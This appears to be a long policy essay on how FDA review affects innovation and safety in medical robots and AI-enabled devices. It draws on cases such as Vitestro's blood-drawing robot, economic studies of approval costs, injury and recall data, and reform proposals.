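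Sudhir Srivastava, a surgeon who runs the Indian company SS Innovations, gave The Robot Report a medical reason why surgeons must stay active even as automation improves: patients' anatomy varies, and operations turn up things nobody expected. He has a commercial interest in this view because his company sells robots that surgeons control. The company keeps surgeons at the controls even though it built its business mainly in India, outside the FDA's authority.

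Hospital purchasing gives companies another reason to be cautious about autonomy. Harrison Lands evaluates investments for UPMC, a large hospital system that also sells insurance. In *Where UPMC Enterprises Sees Opportunities for Innovation in Surgical Robotics*, he writes that some surgical robots cost more than $2 million before maintenance and disposable parts, and that many studies find no difference in patients' outcomes. If a surgeon still has to supervise an autonomous robot throughout the operation, the hospital pays for both the surgeon and the robot. The robot would then have to produce better results or shorter operations to be worth buying.

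### Why Vitestro built a blood-drawing robot anyway

On August 19, 2026, the FDA authorized Aletta, a robot made by the Dutch company Vitestro, through the De Novo route. It is the first standalone robot to draw blood from a patient's arm without an operator's hands-on help. It finds a vein with infrared light and ultrasound, inserts the needle, changes the tubes and applies the bandage. Vitestro took the harder route because any blood-drawing robot is a medical device and this one had no predicate.

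Toon Overbeeke, the founder of a company developing a blood-drawing robot, started with a patient's problem. He told Bristow (2025), in *The Robot Will Now Take Your Blood*, that staff kept missing the veins of a friend's father, who was being treated for cancer, and the friend asked whether technology could help. When Overbeeke took the idea to hospitals and laboratories, they were excited mainly because they couldn't find enough phlebotomists, the people trained to draw blood.

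That shortage explains why Vitestro built a robot that inserts the needle itself. Handheld devices already show nurses where the veins are, and a better one would have been much easier to build and authorize, but every patient would still have needed someone to insert the needle. Gregory Retzinger, who oversees laboratory services at Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago, told Albert (2025) that accuracy mattered but "the biggest thing for us is we need personnel". Vitestro's customers wanted a robot that could work autonomously, whereas a surgeon who enjoys operating may not.

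The company also found investors who could become customers. It raised $70 million in March 2026, five months before the FDA's decision, and MedTech Dive reports that the backers included Mayo Clinic, Sutter Health and the venture arm of Labcorp, a laboratory company that employs phlebotomists. Their investment suggests they expect to use the robot, which makes success more likely. But two hospital systems had also invested in Diligent, so such backing doesn't guarantee success.

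A blood draw is a good task to automate because most failures are mild and common enough to measure. In Vitestro's European trial, Aletta succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time and caused no device-related injuries, according to figures the company presented at a conference. Retzinger puts the first-attempt success rate for his staff at about 92%.

Those figures aren't directly comparable. Aletta inserts the needle only if it finds a suitable vein, and the FDA says its success rate matches or beats that of trained phlebotomists "when it proceeds with a stick". If it found no suitable vein in one patient in ten and succeeded with 95% of the rest, it would get blood on the first attempt from about 86% of all patients. Failing this way would still be safe, because the other patients could see a phlebotomist.

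The FDA required a supervisor trained in phlebotomy to oversee the machine. One supervisor can oversee three machines, so a hospital can still save on staff. By contrast, the FDA's staffing condition for Sedasys, the sedation machine, undercut the savings hospitals wanted from it.

Vitestro's engineering and trials seem to have taken much longer than the FDA's review. Overbeeke founded the company in 2017, and a prototype drew blood from its chief medical officer in 2019. Reaching the European market took five more years, partly because laboratories wanted the whole procedure automated, from tourniquet to bandage. Vitestro hoped to file with the FDA in the second half of 2025. If it did, the review took about eight to fourteen months of a nine-year project. The FDA's demands could still have lengthened the trials before the filing.

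Hospitals may not buy Vitestro's robot even if the FDA authorizes it. Mayo Clinic planned to lead an American study with several hospitals, which Vitestro hoped to start in early 2027 and finish in about five months. Brooke Katzman, who co-directs Mayo's hospital laboratory, told Albert that most health systems would need the robot to connect to their laboratory computer systems. Without that connection, staff have to do a lot of error-prone work by hand. Hospitals would probably ask for both the study and the connection even without FDA review.

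### Starting with one use, or in another country

The FDA authorized Aletta only for adults in outpatient settings. These limits probably didn't restrict Vitestro much at first, because the company had commercial and technical reasons to start in outpatient settings anyway. Its chief medical officer told Bristow that the company would focus first on sites that draw blood from at least 100 patients a day, partly so that patients could still choose a human. The machine is also too large to move easily between hospital rooms. Later versions might work at the bedside, place intravenous lines or collect blood donations.

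Starting with a single operation makes less commercial sense for a surgical robot. Lands argues that a new robot must either be cheap enough for hospitals to buy easily or work for several procedures, so that it doesn't sit idle. He cites small robots that do one job, such as iotaMotion's, which helps surgeons insert cochlear implants. A general-purpose surgical robot that can be promoted for only one operation meets neither condition. The FDA's requirements and the cost of larger studies are therefore more likely reasons than hospital demand for why MIRA and Versius entered the American market that way.

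Launching abroad lets a company earn money and collect data before it applies to the FDA. Vitestro's blood-drawing robot, Aletta, received its CE mark, which allows sale in the European Union, in 2024. By March 2026 Vitestro had used it on more than 10,000 patients, according to *Vitestro Raises $70M In Series B To Expand Autonomous Blood-Draw Robot* (Webb, 2026). Vitestro is a Dutch company, though, so its choice to begin in the Netherlands may have had little to do with regulation.

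Medtronic's Hugo is better evidence that companies launch abroad on purpose. Medtronic runs most of its business from Minnesota, but surgeons first used Hugo on a patient in Chile in 2021, and it reached Europe the same year. The FDA didn't clear it until December 2025. Competition could explain part of that gap, because Intuitive was strongest in the United States and a newcomer might prefer to start elsewhere.

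A company that launches abroad first also exposes foreign patients to the problems of a new machine, as Robodoc's early buyers in Germany discovered. Launching abroad first may also save less time than it used to. Overbeeke says Europe's current rules are stricter than the old ones and require more clinical evaluation, although he found the process relatively smooth and got his CE mark sooner than expected.

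### When authorization helps against competitors

Vitestro's De Novo also opened the cheaper 510(k) route to rival makers of blood-drawing robots, as MedTech Dive notes.

Xenex, which makes ultraviolet disinfection robots, immediately used its FDA authorization as a selling point. After the FDA granted its De Novo request in 2023, the company told hospitals in a press release on Newswise, *FDA Establishes New Medical Device Category*, that the LightStrike+ was the only authorized device of its kind. It also warned that makers and distributors of unauthorized robots could face recalls, injunctions and seizures.

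Xenex may have applied because it expected the FDA to tighten enforcement, because hospitals wanted proof that the robot worked, or because it wanted to put cheaper rivals at a disadvantage. The release at least shows that Xenex saw authorization as a selling point.

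## What studies measure about approval costs and innovation

Company histories can't show what a firm would have built under different rules. Economists have come closer by comparing many devices that faced different levels of review. They have studied heart implants, contact lenses and hospital beds, but not robots, so applying their results to a surgical robot or an exoskeleton takes some guesswork.

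### The extra wait for the first device of its kind

Stern (2017) reports in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* that the first high-risk device of a new kind spends 7.2 months (34%) longer in FDA approval than the next one. Stern roughly estimates that a delay that long costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

An earlier version of the paper, in Stern (2014), *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, explains the method. Stern studied 847 approved devices whose makers applied for premarket approval between 1977 and 2007. The FDA sorts devices into narrow categories called product codes, such as drug-coated stents, and these devices fell into 249 of them. Stern compared the time from application to approval with the order in which companies applied within each code, adjusting for differences such as the company's experience with the FDA and whether the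 device got priority review.

New drugs showed the opposite pattern: approval took about 2% longer for each later place in the queue. Stern's explanation is that drug applications follow a settled format, whereas the right evidence for a device depends on what it is and how doctors put it into the body.

Among cardiovascular devices, Stern found that once she accounted for whether a device was in a new product code, whether its technology was new did not help explain the wait. This suggests that the delay does not come from reviewers needing time to understand a new technology. Stern could separate the two because the FDA sometimes opens a new code for a device that works much like older ones. The FDA first approved implantable defibrillators, which shock the heart back into rhythm, in 1984. From 1997, it put some redesigned versions, such as those with two electrodes in the heart instead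 of one, into new codes. The first device in each new code still waited longer, even though reviewers had known the basic technology for more than a decade.

The delay was associated instead with uncertainty about what an application should contain. Companies first applied to sell drug-coated stents in 2002, but the FDA didn't publish its criteria for judging them until 2008, after it had received five applications and approved four. For these stents and eight other kinds of device, approval times fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, after the FDA published guidance.

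Guidance may not fully explain that. The FDA chooses when to write it, probably after reviewers have learned from several applications, and that experience alone might have made them faster. But if Stern is even partly right, the FDA can shorten the wait for new robots by telling companies earlier what it wants, without lowering its standards. The September 2026 draft on surgical robots should then help makers of surgeon-controlled machines more than makers of the autonomous ones it leaves out.

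Stern also found that companies short of money were less likely to be pioneers. In cardiovascular devices, their share was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers, depending on how Stern defined a shortage of money. Fear of a long review could explain this, but so could the higher cost of inventing something new.

The 7.2 months is an unreliable guide for robots, because few of them go through premarket approval and the data end before De Novo became a practical alternative. Stern also measures from the date a company files, by which time it has usually finished its main trial. Rising and Moscovitch (2015), in *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices*, looked at 27 priority-review devices that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2013 and found that the median length of the main trial was three years. For a company with a new robot, the evidence it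 has to collect could easily matter more than whether it applies before or after its competitors.

### What happened when the FDA lowered a device's class

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied whether companies invent more when the FDA relaxes the rules for one type of device and not for others. The paper covers two kinds of change that need separate treatment. Moves from Class III to Class II replace premarket approval with the 510(k) route, while moves from Class II to Class I usually end review before sale.

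Rogers used a method called difference-in-differences. For patents, say, the estimated effect of a move is

(patents after − patents before, for the reclassified type) − (patents after − patents before, for comparison types).

In a hypothetical example, patents for a reclassified device rise from 8 a year to 24, while patents for comparison devices rise from 8 to 12. The estimated effect is 16 − 4, or 12 patents a year. This estimate is right only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the reclassification. Rogers found no sign that they had been diverging before the change, and repeated the analysis with three comparison groups: device types with similar numbers before the change, types that treat similar conditions, and types the FDA reclassified later.

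The moves from Class III to II covered 12 device types, including daily-wear contact lenses, spinal fusion implants and digital mammography machines. The main moves from Class II to I, in 1996 and 1998, covered simpler products such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing. The table shows results from the December 2025 version of the paper, using Rogers's preferred comparison group. Apart from prices, the figures are yearly averages per device type, and the starting level is the average for the five years before the change.

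| Outcome | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up 11.6, from 8.3 | Up 10.4, from 16.5 (not statistically significant) |
| New products submitted to the FDA | Up 3.0, from 1.0 | No data, as most Class I devices need no submission |
| Companies patenting in the field for the first time | Up 6.4, from 3.9 | Up 5.4, from 7.5 |
| Price of procedures that use the device | No clear change | Down about 27% |
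| Reported hospitalizations | Up 3.0, from 0.25 | Down 1.8, from 0.14 |
| Reported deaths | Up 0.9, from 0.08 (borderline) | Down 0.4, from 0.2 (borderline) |

The results for innovation are much stronger when devices moved from Class III to Class II. Patents more than doubled and new products roughly quadrupled. The companies with the least FDA experience increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced. Rogers also reports a 600% rise in companies submitting a device of any kind for the first time, from a low base of about one such company every 14 years for each device type to one every two years.

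The rise in patents is less certain for moves from Class II to Class I. It is statistically significant with the other two comparison groups but not with the preferred one. It also nearly disappears when Rogers counts only non-drug patents that the patent office classes as medical.

The estimated fall in prices depends on how devices are matched to procedures. Rogers used a language model, which matched 15 device types to outpatient procedures, several of them routine blood tests. Rogers reports a 32% fall, but the estimate is a change of 0.32 on a logarithmic scale, or about 27%. When professional medical coders did the matching, the estimated fall was about 13%.

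After devices moved from Class III to Class II, reports of hospitalization rose by about three a year for each device type in the paper's preferred comparison, a statistically significant increase. The other two comparison groups gave similar but less certain estimates. The abstract's statement that severe adverse events "do not increase" is therefore too reassuring about these moves. It is still unclear whether the devices became more dangerous, because more products on the market would lead to more reports even if each product were just as safe, and Rogers could link too few of these devices to procedures to calculate a rate per use.

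### Changes between versions of the paper

Some of these results have changed considerably since February 2023, when Rogers (2023) reported that moving devices from Class III to Class II cut procedure prices by 40%, based on claims data from one university hospital system. By November, Rogers (2023) found that those moves had no measurable effect on prices, but that moving devices from Class II to Class I cut them by 25%.

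Both 2023 versions of the paper reported that moving devices from Class II to Class I tripled the number of new entrants and improved patent quality tenfold. The December 2025 version reports a 72% rise in new entrants. Its measures of patent quality also rise, but the increases are not statistically significant in the preferred comparison.

The finding that patenting increased after device types moved from Class III to Class II has been more consistent across versions. Rogers estimated the increase at 200% in both 2023 versions and now estimates it at between about 140% and 300%, depending on the comparison group. The paper is stronger evidence that lighter review encourages invention than it is about prices.

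### Fiedler's critique

In the table, reported hospitalizations for devices that moved from Class II to Class I started at 0.14 a year, so they can't have fallen by 1.8. The estimate of 1.8 is possible only because reports rose much more for the comparison devices than for the reclassified ones.

In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a set of slides on an earlier version of the paper, Fiedler offers an explanation unrelated to safety. The FDA's database of adverse events was growing throughout this period. It added reports from hospitals and other facilities in 1991, from distributors and voluntary reporters in 1993, and from manufacturers in 1996, as the FDA was moving many devices to Class I. A small gap between two groups of devices under the old reporting system may be a poor guide to what the gap would have been under the new one.

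In the December 2025 version, Rogers replies by splitting the reports by source. Serious reports from everyone except manufacturers also fell, which partly answers the objection. Rogers adds that the reclassified devices later had about half as many recalls as the comparison devices. This is weaker support because the recall data begin in 2000 and so can't show whether the two groups had similar recall rates before the change.

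Rogers thinks safety improved because of lawsuits. In the 1990s, a 510(k) clearance gave makers substantial protection from injury claims, and they lost that protection when their devices moved to Class I. Safety improved more at large companies, which can't escape a big damages award by going bankrupt. In 2015 the FDA moved more than 200 more device types from Class II to Class I, but by then most of their makers no longer had that protection. Many new companies entered, but safety didn't change. Since a 510(k) generally gives little protection today, moving a robot to Class I now would probably also bring in more competitors without improving safety.

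Fiedler accepts that reclassification can greatly affect patents and the number of companies in a field, but doubts that the effects would carry over to the rest of Class III. The devices the FDA chose to reclassify have "very different profiles" from the others. For example, the FDA relaxed the rules for contact lenses after years of experience with them. Rogers likewise says the results concern improvements to established devices, not radically new ones. They may therefore not apply to autonomous surgical robots, which are very different from established devices.

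The reclassified device most like a robot is a stair-climbing wheelchair, which Rogers left out of the main analysis because its maker, DEKA, had petitioned for the reclassification. Leaving it out was sensible, since patents for devices with petitions jumped in the same year the FDA announced the change, presumably because companies petition when they already have something to sell.

Rogers also estimates how old a type of device should be before the FDA can relax its rules without increasing the share of reports that involve serious events. The estimates are about 30 years for a move from Class III to II and 63 years for a move from Class II to I. Surgeons first used Robodoc on a patient in 1992, so if that date marks the start of surgical robotics, a move to Class I would have to wait until about 2055. The statistical relationship behind the 63-year estimate is weak, but the estimate gives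 no support for exempting surgical robots from review now.

### What the trials themselves are worth

A rule that reduces the number of products can still leave patients better off if it also helps doctors learn which products work. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2015, revised 2018), Grennan and Town tried to measure both effects for coronary stents, mesh tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries.

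One study compared stent use in US and EU hospitals from 2004 to 2013. The FDA required makers to show that a stent was safe and effective, while to sell in the EU they needed only a safety certificate from a private body. Doctors had an average of 39 stents to choose from in the EU and 11 in the United States. Stents that reached both markets were available in the EU ten months earlier.

Stents sold only in Europe also had less published evidence behind them. Companies had published a clinical trial for 85% of the stents that the FDA approved, but for only 20% of those sold just in Europe. The published trials of FDA-approved stents had 4.7 times as many patients.

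To see whether doctors valued the extra information, Grennan and Town looked at how European hospitals used stents while some were in American trials. Use of the stents in those trials increased and became steadier over time. Neither change happened with the other stents, although doctors seemed just as unsure about both groups at the start. The most likely explanation is that European doctors were learning from the American trials. There was almost no sign that they learned from using stents in ordinary practice, where nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient had received and how the patient fared.

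Grennan and Town then built a model of the market to estimate the best amount of testing. They judged each policy by its total surplus, roughly the value of the stents to patients and hospitals plus the makers' profits. European surplus would have risen by 5% to 8% if regulators had required at least six more months of trials. The American rules were statistically indistinguishable from the best policy in the model. In the extreme case where monitoring after sale could teach doctors as much as trials do, at no extra cost, surplus would rise by up to 19%.

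This is the best evidence against the view that FDA trials are mostly a waste of time. It applies most clearly to robots whose quality doctors can't easily judge for themselves. A surgeon will notice a shaky camera on the first day, but could use the sewing robot for a year without knowing whether its stitches leak in 5% of patients or 8%.

However, the model takes the invention of each stent as given, so its estimates leave out any loss from strict rules discouraging companies from inventing devices. Rogers measures some of that loss for other devices, but nobody has combined the two effects for the same product. The American rules could be close to ideal for the stents that existed and still be too strict overall, because they may have kept companies from developing others.

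Europe has since tightened its rules, and researchers there have the same difficulty. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, notes that until recently the claim that the new delays reduce innovation rested largely on companies' self-reports. One newer economic model is based on the fact that a patent keeps running while its owner waits for permission to sell. It predicts that giving makers of the highest-risk devices up to three more years of protection would increase development aimed at the European market by about 13%. No such extension exists, so this prediction depends on the model's assumptions.

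### Why AI devices cluster in radiology

People often use the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices as evidence of what regulation encourages, because the list is public and easy to count. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports the fullest count so far, in which the radiologist Pouyan Golshani and colleagues classified 1,430 devices authorized between September 1995 and December 2025. Radiology accounted for 1,094 of them, or 76.5%, and radiology, cardiovascular, and neurology devices together made up 90.6%. Pathology had nine devices, microbiology six, and obstetrics and gynecology four.

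One would expect this whether the FDA's rules steered developers toward modest products or had no effect at all. The rules could favor software that marks a suspicious spot on a scan, because it usually leaves the decision to a radiologist and its maker can often find a predicate. But the supply of training data could produce the same pattern. Hospitals hold millions of digital scans, many with a radiologist's written report attached, so developers have both the examples and the answers they need to train a model. Many pathologists still examine glass slides under a microscope, so developers in that field have much less data to train on.

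Data and predicates also reinforce each other. The first image-reading products may have appeared in radiology because it had plentiful data. Each one then became a possible predicate, which made the next radiology product cheaper to authorize than, for example, the first one in obstetrics. The 510(k) route could therefore help explain why the radiology cluster grew so large.

The list probably overstates radiology's share of medical AI. A program that reads scans generally needs FDA authorization, whereas one that uses written records to advise doctors may fall under the exclusion for decision support software. The count also includes no devices under a psychiatry panel, but that means little because the FDA generally classifies psychiatric devices under neurology.

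Researchers could learn more by comparing the list with AI projects that haven't reached the FDA. If radiology also made up about three-quarters of the medical AI prototypes in university labs, regulation probably wouldn't be the cause of the cluster. If it made up only a third, projects in other fields would be dropping out more often between the lab and the market, though the reason could be payment as easily as the FDA. According to AuntMinnie, Golshani and colleagues leave the cause of the clustering to future work.

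### The projects that nobody counts

Projects that companies drop before applying to the FDA are a problem for all these studies. Stern states that the data contain approved devices and omit any that companies abandoned before or during review.

Leaving out abandoned projects could bias the results in either direction. Suppose ten companies start work on a new kind of robot, and seven give up because they expect a long review. The remaining three might be the richest and best prepared, and get through fairly quickly. Their approval times would make the FDA look like a minor obstacle, even though the prospect of its review had stopped most of the projects. But if all seven gave up because their robots didn't work, blaming regulation would be just as wrong.

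Rogers partly avoids this problem by counting patents, which companies often file long before they approach the FDA. But a patent doesn't show whether anyone built the machine or whether its designers removed a function. No published study seems to have measured the causal effect of FDA review on which robots companies start, redesign or abandon.

A study of how approval costs affect innovation would have to begin with projects instead of products. Researchers could find robot projects early through federal small-business grants, investment records, patents and trial registrations. They would record what each robot was supposed to do and how much it would do without a human. Every year, they would check whether the team had changed the design or given up. They would ask why at the time, because teams may give a more flattering account later.

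Researchers would also need a rule change that affected some robots and not others. A De Novo grant is a good candidate because it gives rivals a predicate. Researchers could compare the change in the number of new blood-drawing projects after the FDA authorized Aletta in August 2026 with the change over the same period for other bedside tasks that still had no predicate.

Aletta might attract imitators just by proving that the machine works. Because it could be sold in Europe from 2024, before the FDA's decision, the study could check when rivals started work. If they started soon after the European launch, the proof probably mattered more to them than the predicate. If they waited for the FDA's decision, the predicate probably mattered more. One robot is too few to tell, so the study would also have to include other cases, such as exoskeletons after 2014 and disinfection robots after 2023.

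An experiment would be more convincing. The FDA could offer extra early meetings to robot developers and choose among the applicants by lottery. If half of all projects normally fail before filing and the meetings cut that to 35%, researchers would need about 170 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The lottery would probably have to run for several years to reach that number. It would measure the effect of clearer advice, which Stern's results suggest matters, but not the effect of demanding less evidence.

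The FDA holds some of the most useful data in companies' confidential pre-submissions. The agency could match these to later applications and count how many robots companies discussed with it but never submitted, and how many they submitted without a function they had originally planned. It could publish the totals without naming any company. The totals would still leave out robots that companies gave up on before contacting the FDA.

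## What review prevents, what it misses and how it might change

Some of the robots that companies abandoned would probably have hurt people, but nobody counts the injuries avoided. The closest measure is the record of harm from devices that reached patients. It gives a fair idea of which failures get past the FDA, but not of how many more there would be without review.

### Injury reports from surgical robots

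Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) found 10,624 MAUDE reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in those years.

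Many of the faults were crude. In 1,557 reports, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient. Another 1,111 reports involved sparking instruments or damaged tip covers, and included 193 injuries such as burns. In 1,078, instruments moved without a command or failed to work properly, and these reports included 52 injuries and two deaths. Surgeons directly controlled most of these robots, so human control evidently doesn't protect patients from a broken instrument.

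The deaths are harder to interpret. The people who reported the 86 deaths up to 2012 attributed half of them to the ordinary risks of surgery and 7% to mistakes by the surgical team. Almost a third of the reports gave no cause.

The database misses many malfunctions. Its reports imply that robots malfunctioned in about 0.46% of operations, whereas hospitals that published their own records found an average of 3%. Reports can also rise without any change in safety. They increased 32-fold between 2006 and 2013 while operations increased tenfold, partly because the manufacturer changed its reporting practices and the press took an interest. The number of operations is also uncertain because Alemzadeh and colleagues had to estimate it for some years by measuring bar charts in investor presentations. They caution that the reports can't show whether robotic surgery is safer than other surgery.

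*Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) found 66,651 reports between January 2015 and June 2025, against an estimated 15.9 million da Vinci operations. That is 55 injuries and 3 deaths per 100,000 operations, compared with about 83 injuries and deaths combined in the older study. The lower rate may not mean that the robots became safer. The 15.9 million looks like a worldwide total, while the older study counted American operations, and problems in foreign hospitals are probably less likely to reach the FDA.

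Per operation, injuries were reported 30 times as often with the single-incision da Vinci SP as with the standard X and Xi models, and deaths six times as often. The SP is newer, and surgeons use it for a different mix of operations, so the comparison doesn't establish that the robot itself is more dangerous, but the gap is large enough to justify a proper study.

Published surgical studies are more reassuring. *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) pooled them and found that malfunctions injured about 1 patient in 10,000. For other robots, even a rough rate can be hard to find. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) identified 521 reports about robot-assisted hip replacement from 2017 to 2021. More than half the events were hardware failures during surgery,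 but calculating a rate would also require the number of operations.

### The case for review before sale

A low injury rate could mean that FDA review works, or that Intuitive would have built a reliable robot anyway to avoid lawsuits and keep its customers. If Rogers is right that some devices became safer after the FDA stopped reviewing them, liability may prevent some of the injuries that review is meant to prevent.

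The better argument for review is that it can catch harms nobody would notice one at a time. A surgeon who sees a piece of metal fall into a patient knows something has gone wrong. If the sewing robot's stitches leaked slightly more often than a surgeon's, each leak would look like an ordinary complication, and few surgeons would report it. A trial with a comparison group could find the difference. Keyhole surgery for cervical cancer was already routine when a randomized trial showed that it led to worse survival than open surgery.

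Review only helps in this way if it requires the right evidence. DePuy's ASR XL, a metal hip implant, went through the 510(k) route in 2005 without a clinical trial. The FDA reviewed it mainly for its resemblance to older implants. DePuy recalled it and a related implant in 2010, after about 93,000 people worldwide had received one of the two. British records showed that roughly one in eight patients needed another operation within five years.

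### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

A recall doesn't always take a product off the market, because a company can often correct the problem with a software update or new instructions. The number of recalls therefore roughly indicates how often companies find faults after sale, but it is a poor measure of injuries.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recall events. About 43% of those events came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general.

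The 43% is a share of events, not of devices, and one device can account for many events. Companies recalled about 3% of the devices within a year and 8% within five.

The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjusting for the type of company and other factors. They were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee, Kramer and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Alternatively, big companies may have more customers to notice faults and more staff to handle recalls. If so, a device could have no recalls just because few people use it.

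*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices authorized by August 2024, of which companies had recalled 43. The result most relevant to robots is that companies recalled 12% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2% of those that were software alone. After adjustment, the recall hazard was about 4.5 times as high for the combined devices (95% credible interval 1.9 to 10.7).

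Recalls were less strongly linked to the lack of a clinical study. Companies recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But after adjustment, the estimated risk of recall within a year for a typical product combining hardware and software was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty in each estimate was far larger than the difference between them. Much of the unadjusted difference may come from which kinds of device get studied.

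### AI in a sinus surgery system

In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to TruDi, a navigation system that shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, found that the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in roughly the three years before the change, including one of an injury, and at least 100 afterward. At least ten patients were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, including two who had strokes after damage to a major artery.

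Both stroke patients are suing, and one suit alleges that Acclarent set a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury.

Without the number of operations before and after the change, nobody can calculate whether the risk went up. TruDi may simply have become more popular. The case does show that "the surgeon remains in control" can be weak reassurance, because a surgeon who relies on a screen to locate an instrument may be unable to tell when the screen is wrong.

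### How many AI-enabled devices had clinical studies

In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) read the FDA's public documents for the same 903 devices. They found a clinical study for 56%, an explicit statement that there was none for 24%, and no information for the rest. At least 193 of the 505 studies used existing data, which for image-reading software usually means old scans. Only 12 were identified as randomized trials, but about half the summaries didn't describe the study design.

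In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 devices to registered trials. Three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival or the ability to function.

Both counts can be right, because the second is much stricter. It relies largely on trial registration numbers in the FDA's summaries, so it can miss a trial if the company left the number out. It also treats diagnostic accuracy as an indirect outcome, so the 900-person trial of LumineticsCore, the eye-screening software, wouldn't count as a test of patient outcomes, even though accuracy was a sensible thing to measure. Software that sharpens scans also doesn't need a trial that measures deaths.

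Surgical robots act directly on the patient, but a review of those with FDA decisions from 2015 to 2023 found clinical data for only 13 of the 42 surgeon-controlled robots.

### Why both sides use these findings

People who want stricter review cite the missing studies and early recalls as evidence that the FDA allows too many products onto the market, while people who want lighter review can cite them as evidence that companies spend money and months on a process that gives doctors little information about whether a product helps patients.

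The 510(k) can be too light a review for a new function and still burden a small company. A start-up seeking one waits an average of 144 days, but much of what it proves is that its product resembles an older one. Alexander Everhart, a device regulation expert at Washington University, told Reuters that makers of AI-enabled devices often cite earlier products that had no AI.

Scrutiny also depends heavily on novelty, which is a poor guide to danger. Xenex had to go through De Novo for a robot that disinfects empty rooms. A company that adds software to a navigation system for use near the carotid artery may need only a 510(k). Moving some review effort from novel, low-risk products to familiar, riskier ones could improve safety without adding to the total burden.

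Staff losses make both complaints worse. According to the Reuters investigation, 15 of about 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025, and two former employees said the workload had nearly doubled for some reviewers. A reviewer with twice as many files is likely to be slower and to miss more. Hiring reviewers might help more companies and patients in the next two years than a new legal framework would.

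### Authorizing surgical robots by function

One proposal would have the FDA authorize surgical robots for functions such as sewing tissue, not for named operations. Medtech Insight reports that at the FDA's 2015 workshop, industry speakers and doctors wanted the agency to treat robots like other surgical tools, and Intuitive proposed a new regulatory approach to do this. Intuitive and the surgeons disagreed about who should lead the training, and patient safety depends more on training when the authorization is broad.

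The injury data give the FDA a reason to resist generalizing from one type of operation to another. In Alemzadeh and colleagues' study, reported deaths were nine times as common in heart, chest, head and neck operations as in gynecology, urology and general surgery. Much of that difference reflects how sick the patients were and how dangerous the operations are. But if surgeons struggle more with a robot in a crowded space near major blood vessels, data from gallbladder removal won't show it.

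A reasonable compromise would be to group operations by the kind of harm they can do. A robot tested in gallbladder removal might also be authorized for hernia repair, while cancer operations would require evidence on recurrence. This would mostly help companies like Virtual Incision and CMR Surgical, which entered the American market with one operation each. Hospitals would probably see more general-purpose robots competing with the da Vinci, nearly all directly controlled by a surgeon. The change would help the sewing robot much less, because its software would still need testing on each kind of tissue.

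### Gottlieb's plan for AI built in academic hospitals

Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves. He argues that the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the plan.

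Review currently applies unevenly to healthcare AI. Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* reports that most academic centers building their own AI consider it exempt from FDA oversight because they believe the agency regulates only companies that sell across state lines. According to UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, IRBs have borrowed FDA standards to judge the risk of AI studies, so a researcher may face more review than a medical records vendor deploying an equivalent model.

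A separate framework could let a hospital test and improve a model on its own patients without preparing a commercial application. But a hospital has an incentive to judge a model favorably if it has paid for it, and a bad prediction harms a patient just as much when the model comes from a university. Former FDA commissioner Robert Califf has also warned that no US health system can currently validate an AI algorithm in use, a problem that would extend to hospitals testing their own models. Congress would also have to decide when a model that spreads to other hospitals becomes a commercial product.

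Healthcare Dive notes that Gottlieb is a partner at the venture capital firm New Enterprise Associates and sits on the board of Tempus AI, which sells medical AI. Congress should hear from people without such ties, though his ties aren't a reason to dismiss the plan.

The plan would probably have little effect on robots. A university hospital can write software that predicts which patients will deteriorate, but it normally buys its surgical robots and can't change how they move without the manufacturer's help. If anything, lighter review for models built in hospitals would draw academic engineers further toward prediction software.

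### Less review before sale and more monitoring after it

Under one proposal, the FDA would let some products onto the market with less evidence if their makers track how they perform. A 2016 Stanford panel suggested something similar. Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank that favors free markets, argues for focusing monitoring on devices with unpredictable output. It warns that badly designed rules can hurt patients by delaying lifesaving products, and can add costs where variable output endangers nobody.

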